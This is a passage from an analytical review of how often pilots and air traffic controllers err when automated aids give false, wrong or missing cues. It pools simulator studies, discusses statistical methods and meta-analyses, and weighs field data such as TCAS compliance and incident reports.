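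### Agreement on false warnings

The two student experiments agree closely when the training is comparable. Students in the first experiment followed 65% of the wrong directives. In the second, crews who received the same instructions and learned that they could check directives followed 64%. The second experiment's overall rate was lower, at 54%, because other crews received stricter instructions or learned about automation bias.

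It is reasonable to combine the two comparable groups because they had the same simulator, kind of aid and scoring rule. The combined rate is 65% (interval 58% to 71%) if the second experiment divided its 96 crews evenly between the three kinds of training. The degrees of freedom in Skitka's test confirm that she analysed 96 crews, not 144 individuals. This is the best-replicated rate among these studies, but both experiments came from one laboratory and tested undergraduates.

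The other two results do not fit that rate. The students in Dixon's study accepted 35% of false alarms. The gap of 30 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, even after the correction for overdispersion.

The error rate for the false fire message is an outlier on the high side. The number of pilots is missing, but a small group would be enough to show this. If the true rate were 75%, the top of the interval for Skitka's first experiment, 11 out of 11 pilots would shut down the engine only about 4% of the time. So if at least 11 pilots took part and all of them shut down the engine, they were more likely to act than the students were.

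An analyst assessing a false warning should use the closest case, because an average of the pilots and both sets of students would describe none of them. The fire message is the closest case for a warning that operators have trained to act on at once, and Dixon's experiment is the closest for an aid that operators know gives constant false alarms.

### Agreement on wrong advice

In three studies, each professional pilot or crew received one piece of wrong advice. Those who accepted it numbered 3 of 4, 4 of 10 and 4 of 12, and these rates do not differ significantly (exact test, p = 0.48). The combined rate is 11 of 26, or 42%, with an interval from 23% to 63%. Counting as acceptances the three helicopter pilots who began to follow the screen and then stopped raises the rate to 14 of 26, or 54%, with an interval from 33% to 73%.

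However, the test found no significant difference mainly because the studies are so small. If the same three percentages had come from three times as many pilots, the differences between them would have been statistically significant.

Pooling is still more defensible here than for false warnings. All the participants were professionals, and each faced one failure, in the middle or at the end of otherwise plausible work, with evidence against the advice. The 42% is a fair summary of these three studies but a poor prediction for a fourth aid, because choosing a risky route to avoid a turbulent one is quite a different decision from shutting down an engine that a screen has misdiagnosed.

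### Agreement on unannounced events

The difference between Skitka's two miss rates, 41% and 31%, could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13). Van den Eijkel's rate of 40% for pilots using autopilot falls between them. Dixon's students missed only 5%. A test across all four rates finds more variation than chance would explain (p ≈ 0.03), but without Dixon's result, the remaining variation could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.25).

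The spread between observed rates has two sources. One is sampling error, which shrinks as studies get larger. The other is between-study variance, the spread that would remain even if every study had tested thousands of people, because the true error probability varies with the task, the aid and the participants. A random-effects model is a statistical model that includes both.

It is usual to fit the model to the log odds of an error, ln(p / (1 − p)), so that the results convert back to probabilities between 0 and 100%. Let m be the average log odds, SE its standard error and τ² the between-study variance. A 95% interval for the average depends only on SE, which already includes some of the disagreement between studies. A 95% range for the true rate in a new study has to include the between-study variance again:

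m ± t × √(τ² + SE²).

The multiplier t comes from the t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of studies minus two. For the four experiments, m = −0.76, τ² = 0.18, SE = 0.28 and t = 4.3. These values give an average miss rate of 32%, with an interval from 21% to 45%, and a range for a new study of 5% to 80%. NASA's pooled rate for unexpected events is also 32%, but this is a coincidence.

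Testing more people in the same four experiments would narrow the first interval but leave much of the second interval's width, because a new system may differ from the tested ones as much as they differ from each other. The second interval is probably too narrow, since two of the four experiments shared a laboratory, a simulator and an aid. With only three studies, such an interval would be almost useless, because the multiplier rises to 12.7. The same method applied to the wrong-advice studies gives an interval from under 1% to 99%, even if the between-study variance is zero.

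Pooling Skitka's two experiments makes sense and gives a miss rate of about 33%, with an interval from 28% to 38%. Pooling all four is useful mainly for showing how wide the range is. The 55% from Mosier's airline pilots lies inside that range but cannot be included in the calculation without a count.

### Agreement on missed conflicts

Only one count is available for controllers whose conflict probe failed to announce a conflict: probably 9 out of 12 missed it. Metzger and Parasuraman found that controllers detected the conflict better without the aid than when it failed. This agrees in direction, but without counts it cannot be pooled with the 9 out of 12. If the groups in Bowden and colleagues' experiment were equal in size, at least half of the participants with only a highlighting aid missed its failure. That is compatible with a miss rate of 75%, but also with almost any other rate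 above 50%, and those participants were probably students. An analyst who needs a number for controllers has to use the interval from 43% to 95%.

### What could explain the differences?

Of the possible explanations for why the studies disagree, scoring is the easiest to test, because researchers can apply two scoring rules to the same people. Switching rules changes the error rate from 33% to 58% for the helicopter pilots in Pritchett's study, and from 0% to 40% for the pilots on autopilot in van den Eijkel's. Differences this large could account for much of the disagreement between studies that score errors differently.

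Skitka's training groups also provide direct evidence that what operators know affects how often they follow wrong cues. Crews who were taught about automation bias followed 43% of the wrong directives, while crews who were told only that they could check the directives followed 64%. Knowing what to expect probably also explains most of the low rates among Dixon's students.

Ease of checking the automation does not explain those low rates. If it were the main influence, Dixon's students should have made more errors than Skitka's, because Dixon's gauge was harder to read. Ease of checking may still matter a good deal in cockpits, but none of the experiments in the table varied it alone.

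Some evidence suggests that first failures are more dangerous than later ones. In NASA's off-nominal data, pilots missed 48% of first events and 29% of later ones, but few of those events were automation failures, and the difference appeared only for events outside the cockpit window. Skitka's report gives only each student's total across six failures, so it can't show whether students became more careful after the first wrong directive. The original records could, if they survive.

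Event importance may affect the two kinds of error differently. Mosier's pilots missed important unannounced events less often than trivial ones, yet nearly all the pilots obeyed the most alarming false message. Importance seems to make pilots check some instruments more often, and it also makes a warning riskier to ignore. The accounts of the 1998 study do not break the 55% down by event, so it is unknown how much less often pilots missed the important events.

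The effect of time pressure is almost impossible to separate from the effects of other factors. Pilots choosing a route had much longer to think than pilots with a fire message, and fewer of them made the error. But the two groups also differed in the kind of aid, the drawbacks of the alternative and the training for the event. No group of studies in the table has more than five rates, which is too few for a regression to separate the effects of so many differences. Researchers would need to vary two or three of these factors within one experiment, as Skitka did with training.

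### Selective publication

Published rates may be too high if researchers tend to publish experiments in which many operators erred. A study in which every pilot noticed the false warning would have been harder to present as evidence of automation bias. The usual statistical checks for missing studies would have almost no power here because there are so few rates for each kind of error.

Selective publication could distort comparisons with unaided control even more. With ten people in each group, an exact test can find a difference significant at the 5% level only if the error rates differ by at least 50 percentage points. If automation really raised the error rate by 30 points, and journals published only significant results from groups of this size, every published difference would overstate the effect by at least 20 points.

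Researchers published some weaker results, which suggests that the filter against them was not that strict. Layton's comparison of four pilots with one is far from statistically significant, Williams reported no effect of automation on response times, and van den Eijkel's results come from a master's thesis, which would be available to readers regardless of its findings. Several of the most detailed sources are reports to government agencies, which have less reason than journals to prefer striking results.

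Later writers also cite the published results selectively. They repeat the 100% error rate for the fire message and the 75% for the checklist much more often than the 25% for crews with paper checklists, and some cite Layton's 40% without the 10% for pilots who received no suggestion. They rarely cite Dixon's 5% alongside Mosier's 55%. A reader who knew only the popular figures would think operators nearly always err when automation fails.

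### What the meta-analyses add

The largest meta-analyses (statistical combinations of several studies' results) on this subject do not estimate the probability of an error after an automation failure, so they cannot replace the rates in the table.

NASA's analysis of off-nominal events has by far the most data, with 298 misses in 938 opportunities. If every observation were independent and had the same miss probability, the interval would be 29% to 35%. But Hooey and colleagues found that detection depended on the phase of flight, how much pilots expected the event, where it appeared and which displays they had. Miss rates in the main categories ranged from 23% for later events outside the window to 50% for first ones. The interval therefore describes the average for that mixture of studies and is not a suitable range for a new cockpit.

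The FAA's 65% reliability threshold for a useful aid comes from a line that Rein and colleagues fitted to 34 comparisons. In that fit, reliability accounts for only 24% of the variation in how much an aid helped or harmed performance.

Aids with the same reliability had very different effects. Among those that were right 67% of the time, the benefit ranged from 0.07 standard deviations for certified controllers detecting conflicts to 3.23 in an artificial search task. Among those that were right 95% of the time, it ranged from 0.43 to 6.46. The line fitted to the published data predicts a benefit of about 1.0 for a new aid that is right 80% of the time. However, the 95% range for a single comparison runs from −2.3 to 4.4, so such an aid could do serious harm or a great deal of good.

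Rein and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by drawing 34 comparisons at random from the original 34, allowing repeats, and refitting the line. They did this a million times, which produced the interval from 39% to 72%. The method treats the comparisons as independent evidence, which is a problem because they come from only 12 studies and several measure the same people in two ways.

Averaging the results for each level of reliability within each study leaves 18 points. A line fitted to these points crosses zero benefit at 61% reliability, close to the original estimate, but the relationship between reliability and benefit is no longer statistically significant (p ≈ 0.09). It would be surprising if reliability made no difference, so these data are probably too sparse to locate a threshold.

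The FAA's estimate of 65% is close to the earlier estimate of 70% by Wickens and Dixon, but nine of the FAA's 12 studies were also in the earlier review, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the reviews had used separate studies. The earlier review's narrower interval, 63% to 77%, comes from scoring comparisons by statistical significance, so it partly reflects how many people each study tested.

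Both reviews also required that participants had encountered the automation's errors in training or at least knew it was imperfect. This rule makes sense for testing whether a mediocre aid is worth having, but it excludes the case that matters most for a highly reliable system: an operator encountering a failure for the first time, with no reason to expect it.

Rein and colleagues also looked for thresholds based on other measures of the aid's accuracy. Neither the share of real events that the aid announced nor the share of its alerts that were correct predicted the benefit. More false alarms appeared to reduce the benefit (p = 0.06), but without four extreme results out of 22, they appeared to increase it (p = 0.08). Because the direction of the relationship depends on those four results, it is not a basis for a design rule. Rein and colleagues concluded that an accuracy requirement for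 air traffic control would need input from working controllers, which seems right given how little of the data came from controllers.

Computer models of pilot error can simulate thousands of failures, but they have not made up for the shortage of data. Wickens and colleagues reviewed 25 articles on such models, which described 17 separate modelling exercises. Only nine included data that could test the model even partly, and none tested its predicted error rates quantitatively. Five of the papers modelled the same 12 wrong turns, which 18 crews had made while taxiing in a simulator.

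The reviewers explain that errors are rare, which makes it hard to measure a stable rate for a model to reproduce. They suggest modelling what leads to errors instead, such as lapses of attention and high workload.

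## Do simulator error rates apply to real operations?

Simulators differ from real operations in ways that could make their error rates too low or too high. The difference with the best evidence is surprise. Pilots who handle an expected emergency correctly often handle the same emergency badly when it is unexpected. Studies that warn participants about automation failures therefore probably understate how often people err at a first failure in service, though field data can't show by how much. Crews in European airspace correctly followed only 38% to 55% of the collision-avoidance commands they received, but those were responses to working alerts, whereas the simulator rates concern wrong or missing cues.

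### Pilots who know what is coming

NASA psychologist Steve Casner and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested the effect of surprise on active Boeing 747 pilots in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). The 18 pilots faced the same emergencies in a realistic 747 simulator, both as presented in training and in an unfamiliar form. All 18 responded correctly to the familiar form, but they often struggled or made critical errors in the unfamiliar one, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

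The emergencies were a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* lists the measures, which included response times, altitude loss, pitch attitude, errors and successful recoveries. Surprised pilots took longer to respond, carried out the procedures less accurately and varied more in their responses. Neither account gives the number of pilots who made a critical error, so the study suggests that surprise worsens performance but does not provide an error rate. The perfect score is also imprecise, because 18 correct responses out of 18 are compatible with a true error rate of up to 19% for each event.

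Geven's explanation is that ordinary drills leave out the step of recognising the emergency. The probability of a correct response has two factors:

P(correct response) = P(recognises the event) × P(responds correctly | recognises it).

Studies that tell pilots what to expect can understate error rates, because the pilots don't have to recognise the event themselves. Suppose pilots recognise a surprising event in time 60% of the time, and then respond correctly 95% of the time. Their overall error rate is 43%, but a study that told them what to expect would find a rate of 5%.

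Casner's events were not automation failures, so his results are no basis for adjusting the error rates from automation studies. But they suggest that those rates are most likely to be too low for a first failure in service when the participants had reason to expect trouble, as Dixon's students, the Illinois drone pilots and van den Eijkel's pilots did.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, used a stricter design. Twenty airline pilots first practised recovering from eight stalls and other upsets. Each then faced an identical stall twice, once after a warning and once as a surprise, and half faced the surprise first. To mislead the pilots, the researchers told them that the next part of the session was about motion illusions, and asked them to rate their motion sickness just as the stall began.

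Surprised pilots had significantly more difficulty following the recovery procedure. They had practised it shortly before, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. Questionnaires and physiological measures confirmed that the pilots were surprised, a check that Casner's team did not report. However, the pilots had to look away from the flight instruments to read the sickness scale beside the throttles, so distraction may account for part of the effect. The researchers also scored steps such as disconnecting the automatic throttle first, and a pilot could miss one and still recover.

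There is no general way to correct simulator error rates for surprise. In a review for the FAA, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) concluded that a formal meta-analysis of this research was not possible. The closest available evidence is NASA's comparison of first and later off-nominal events, but few of those events involved failed automation.

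### Being watched and being safe

Knowing that someone is watching could also make participants check their instruments more carefully than usual. The evidence for this is weak. Holding pilots accountable made no significant difference in Mosier's 1998 simulation, but the experimenters observed all the pilots, so the comparison could not show how they behave when nobody is watching.

Simulator error rates could be too high because the pilots are in no danger. They have less reason to double-check a doubtful warning and may shut down an engine more readily than on a real flight. But fear could impair performance on real flights, in which case the simulator rates would be too low.

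*Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise* (Kinney, 2018) measured heart rate, pupil size and gaze in students, private pilots and commercial pilots as they handled expected and unexpected engine failures and stalls in a stationary simulator. An unexpected engine failure raised pilots' heart rates and widened their pupils, so even a simple simulator can cause some alarm. Participants performed worse in the unexpected events, but those who performed poorly were not the more aroused ones. In the unexpected stall, the poor performers' gaze suggested that they had not recognised what was happening.

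These results suggest that the main problem is recognition rather than fear, at least at the level of stress a simulator can produce. A real fire would be much more frightening, and an experiment can't ethically reproduce that fear. Real danger could therefore raise or lower error rates.

### Equipment, procedures and staged failures

Unfamiliar equipment could make error rates higher in simulators than in real operations. Van den Eijkel's airline pilots flew a small propeller aircraft, and Landman's cockpit resembled that of a Boeing 737, which only five of her 20 pilots mainly flew. But Casner's pilots made critical errors in a simulator of the aircraft they flew for a living, so such errors don't require unfamiliar equipment. When the same pilots fly two conditions in the same simulator, unfamiliarity could raise the error rate in both, but it can't easily explain a difference between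 them.

Many experiments also leave out an airline's own procedures, including checks by a second pilot. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an FAA-led study of how crews manage an aircraft's flight path, which found that crews were not following standard procedures as expected. Errors in programming the flight management system were also very common, especially under high workload. Adding company procedures to a simulation would therefore probably reduce errors, but by less than if crews always followed them.

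Some of the simulated failures are more open than others to the objection that they are contrived. A false fire message with none of five supporting indications may be an unusual way for a warning system to fail. In Landman's stall scenario, a tailwind cut airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator silently adjusted the trim to raise the nose. Participants may also accept something odd because they assume the experimenters intended it.

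However, real failures can also be unusual. Hancock and colleagues think unexpected events will become rarer and less alike as automation improves. If so, there may be no typical failure for experimenters to copy, and the error rate in one staged event would be a poor predictor of the rate in the next real one, even if the simulator were perfect.

### Controllers and real conflict alerts

Field studies avoid these objections because they examine real events, not staged ones. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at US centres. For each alert, the study recorded whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, how long the controller took to respond and whether the aircraft came too close together.

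About 234 of the alerts (47%) were false. Centres with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true ones, or more losses of separation. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, by contrast, student pilots complied less as a traffic alert became more prone to false alarms. One likely reason for the difference is that controllers can see the conflict for themselves. They often acted before the alert, so it was usually a backup rather than their main source of information. (The comparison is also between centres, so it could reveal only a fairly strong relationship unless there were many of them.)

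The study gives no rate for either kind of automation error. Calculating a commission rate would require knowing how many of the roughly 234 false alerts were followed by an unnecessary change by the controller. The abstract does not give that number, and controllers would already have planned some of the changes. An omission rate cannot be calculated because the sample was drawn from alerts, so it excludes any conflict that the software failed to announce.

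Other field data on controllers have similar limits. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts in its sample from US centres, approach control facilities and towers. A missing response was not necessarily an error, because many of the alerts were very brief. An alert can also continue after the controller has dealt with the problem, because the software has not detected the solution. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) distinguishes these nuisance alerts from alerts that were never justified, but controllers are right to ignore both.

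Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) report that experts judged 313 short-term conflict alerts, or 99.9%, to be false. (The percentage does not fit the count, since even one true alert among 314 would make it 99.7%.) In a survey of 26 controllers, 19 said that false alerts increased their workload, and ten said the alerts reduced their awareness of the situation. The sample contained almost no true alerts, so the study can't show whether the controllers would have missed one.

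### Pilots and collision-avoidance commands

The largest set of field data concerns the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems possible, gives the pilot a command (a "resolution advisory"), such as to climb, descend or level off.

Michalski and Drozdowski studied these commands for EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022). They used 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Aircraft received 1,256 initial advisories, about one per 7,000 flight hours, so a pilot could go years without one.

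They scored the responses in two ways. The strict method used only the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory. The lenient method also took into account what the aircraft was doing beforehand and how fast it could change. The table compares the two methods on the same 1,029 advisories, using counts added up from the report's breakdowns.

| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Lenient method |
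|---|---|---|
| Followed | 388 (38%) | 561 (55%) |
| Too weak | 247 (24%) | 318 (31%) |
| No response | No separate category | 94 (9%) |
| Opposite | 348 (34%) | 10 (1%) |
| Excessive | 46 (4%) | 46 (4%) |

The gap in opposite responses exists mainly because aircraft need time to change direction. In the standard model, the pilot takes five seconds to react, and vertical speed then changes by about 480 feet per minute every second. If an aircraft climbing at 2,500 feet per minute receives a command to level off, a textbook response would slow the climb to about 1,050 feet per minute after eight seconds. The strict method could count this as opposite because the aircraft is still climbing. The lenient method counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction.

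Differences in scoring could explain much of the earlier disagreement about how often pilots follow TCAS advisories. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Survey* notes that earlier sources put the share not followed anywhere from 1% to 35%. In the radar data, the compliance rate differs by 17 percentage points depending on the scoring method, while the usual 95% margin of error is only about three points.

Pilots followed level-off advisories more often than commands to climb or descend. Under the lenient method, European pilots followed 44 of 148 climb advisories (30%) and 41 of 122 descend advisories (34%). Rates were higher in earlier US radar data, at 41% and 59%. The European rates exclude responses that were too weak or excessive. Counting those, pilots moved in the required direction after 198 of the 270 commands (73%).

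In most cases of non-compliance, crews did not follow a working alert, which is neither a commission error nor an omission error. Some of these may not have been mistakes, because US rules let crews disregard an advisory if following it would be unsafe or if they can see the other aircraft and are certain of avoiding it. Swiss pilots have to obey at once, according to *Resolution advisories* (2025), a page from the Swiss aviation regulator, FOCA. Seeing the other aircraft probably doesn't fully explain the non-compliance, because compliance was also poor at high altitudes, where pilots are less likely to see it in time.

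Many level-off advisories were also unnecessary in hindsight. TCAS typically issues them when two aircraft are quickly approaching adjacent assigned altitudes, where both would have levelled off 1,000 feet apart anyway. A pilot who waits to level off until the assigned altitude may be trusting air traffic control's plan over the alert. These data help estimate P(operator does not respond | automation is right), but they can't replace the simulator rates for cues that are wrong or absent.

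### Why accident and incident reports lack a denominator

Accident reports describe real people, real danger and real failures, but they leave out most of the failures that crews handled successfully. Let q be the probability that a crew errs after an automation failure. Let e be the share of those errors that lead to a report, and c the share of successfully handled failures that do. The share of reports that describe an error is then

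q × e / [q × e + (1 − q) × c].

In an invented example, automation fails 1,000 times and crews err on 100 of those occasions, an error rate of 10%. If half of the errors are reported but only 2% of the successes are, there are 50 reports of errors and 18 of successes. Errors then make up 74% of the reports, more than seven times the true rate. An analyst can't correct for this without knowing what share of errors and what share of successes are reported.

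Reports can also make operators look better than they are. A pilot who never notices an unannounced event will not report it unless something goes wrong later. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, reviewed 245 reports of stall warnings and problems with stall warning systems over five years. Crews dealt with almost all of them promptly, and none led to a stall. But about 70% of the warnings were genuine, and only a minority of the system problems produced a false warning. The reports therefore show little about how crews respond to false warnings, and nothing about how they respond to stalls that the system fails to announce.

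Reports may also describe the response inaccurately. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Bulletin* advises investigators to combine pilots' accounts of an advisory with radar and onboard recordings, because the accounts alone are unlikely to show what happened. The false memories in the engine-fire experiments support this advice.

Even the count of errors is incomplete. Massy-Beresford reports in *Automation Dependence Evident Globally, ICAO Study Suggests* that a working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) found that pilots around the world depend too much on automation and that investigations under-report this dependence. For example, an investigator who records only that the crew let the airspeed fall may not establish whether they were relying on the automatic throttle to maintain it. The FAA-led study of flight paths drew partly on such records and did not give frequencies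 for the errors it listed.

### What operational monitoring could add

Routine monitoring can include uneventful flights, but it still has to record the relevant events. Michalski and Drozdowski also looked for aircraft with TCAS set to a mode that shows nearby traffic but gives no commands. In 14 days, 696 of 122,068 airline flights (0.6%) spent at least five minutes in this mode above about 10,000 feet. They believe most of these crews had selected it by mistake, which a crew could easily overlook because other aircraft still appear on the display.

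This is one of the closest field measurements to an omission error rate, but it is calculated over all flights. Calculating how often crews fail to notice a wrong mode after selecting it would require the number of flights on which they selected one, including those on which they noticed within five minutes. The researchers excluded periods that short because pilots sometimes use the mode deliberately. The original mistake was also usually a crew error rather than an automation failure.

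Newer monitoring does not yet measure how often pilots act on wrong alerts or miss events that trigger no alert. The Swiss regulator's 2025 page covers advisories reported in 2024 and reports that they have been more frequent since 2022, but a count of advisories does not measure how pilots responded. IATA, the airline trade association, planned to add measures of compliance to its exchange of airline flight data in 2025. Onboard recordings should give more accurate response times than radar, which updates only every four seconds, but they would still mainly measure responses to working alerts.

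To estimate the missing probability, airlines and air traffic services would have to identify automation failures independently of what the operator did. They could check every alert against recorded data and count how often crews acted on the false ones. Unannounced events are harder to find because someone would have to search recordings of apparently normal flights for moments when a warning should have sounded.
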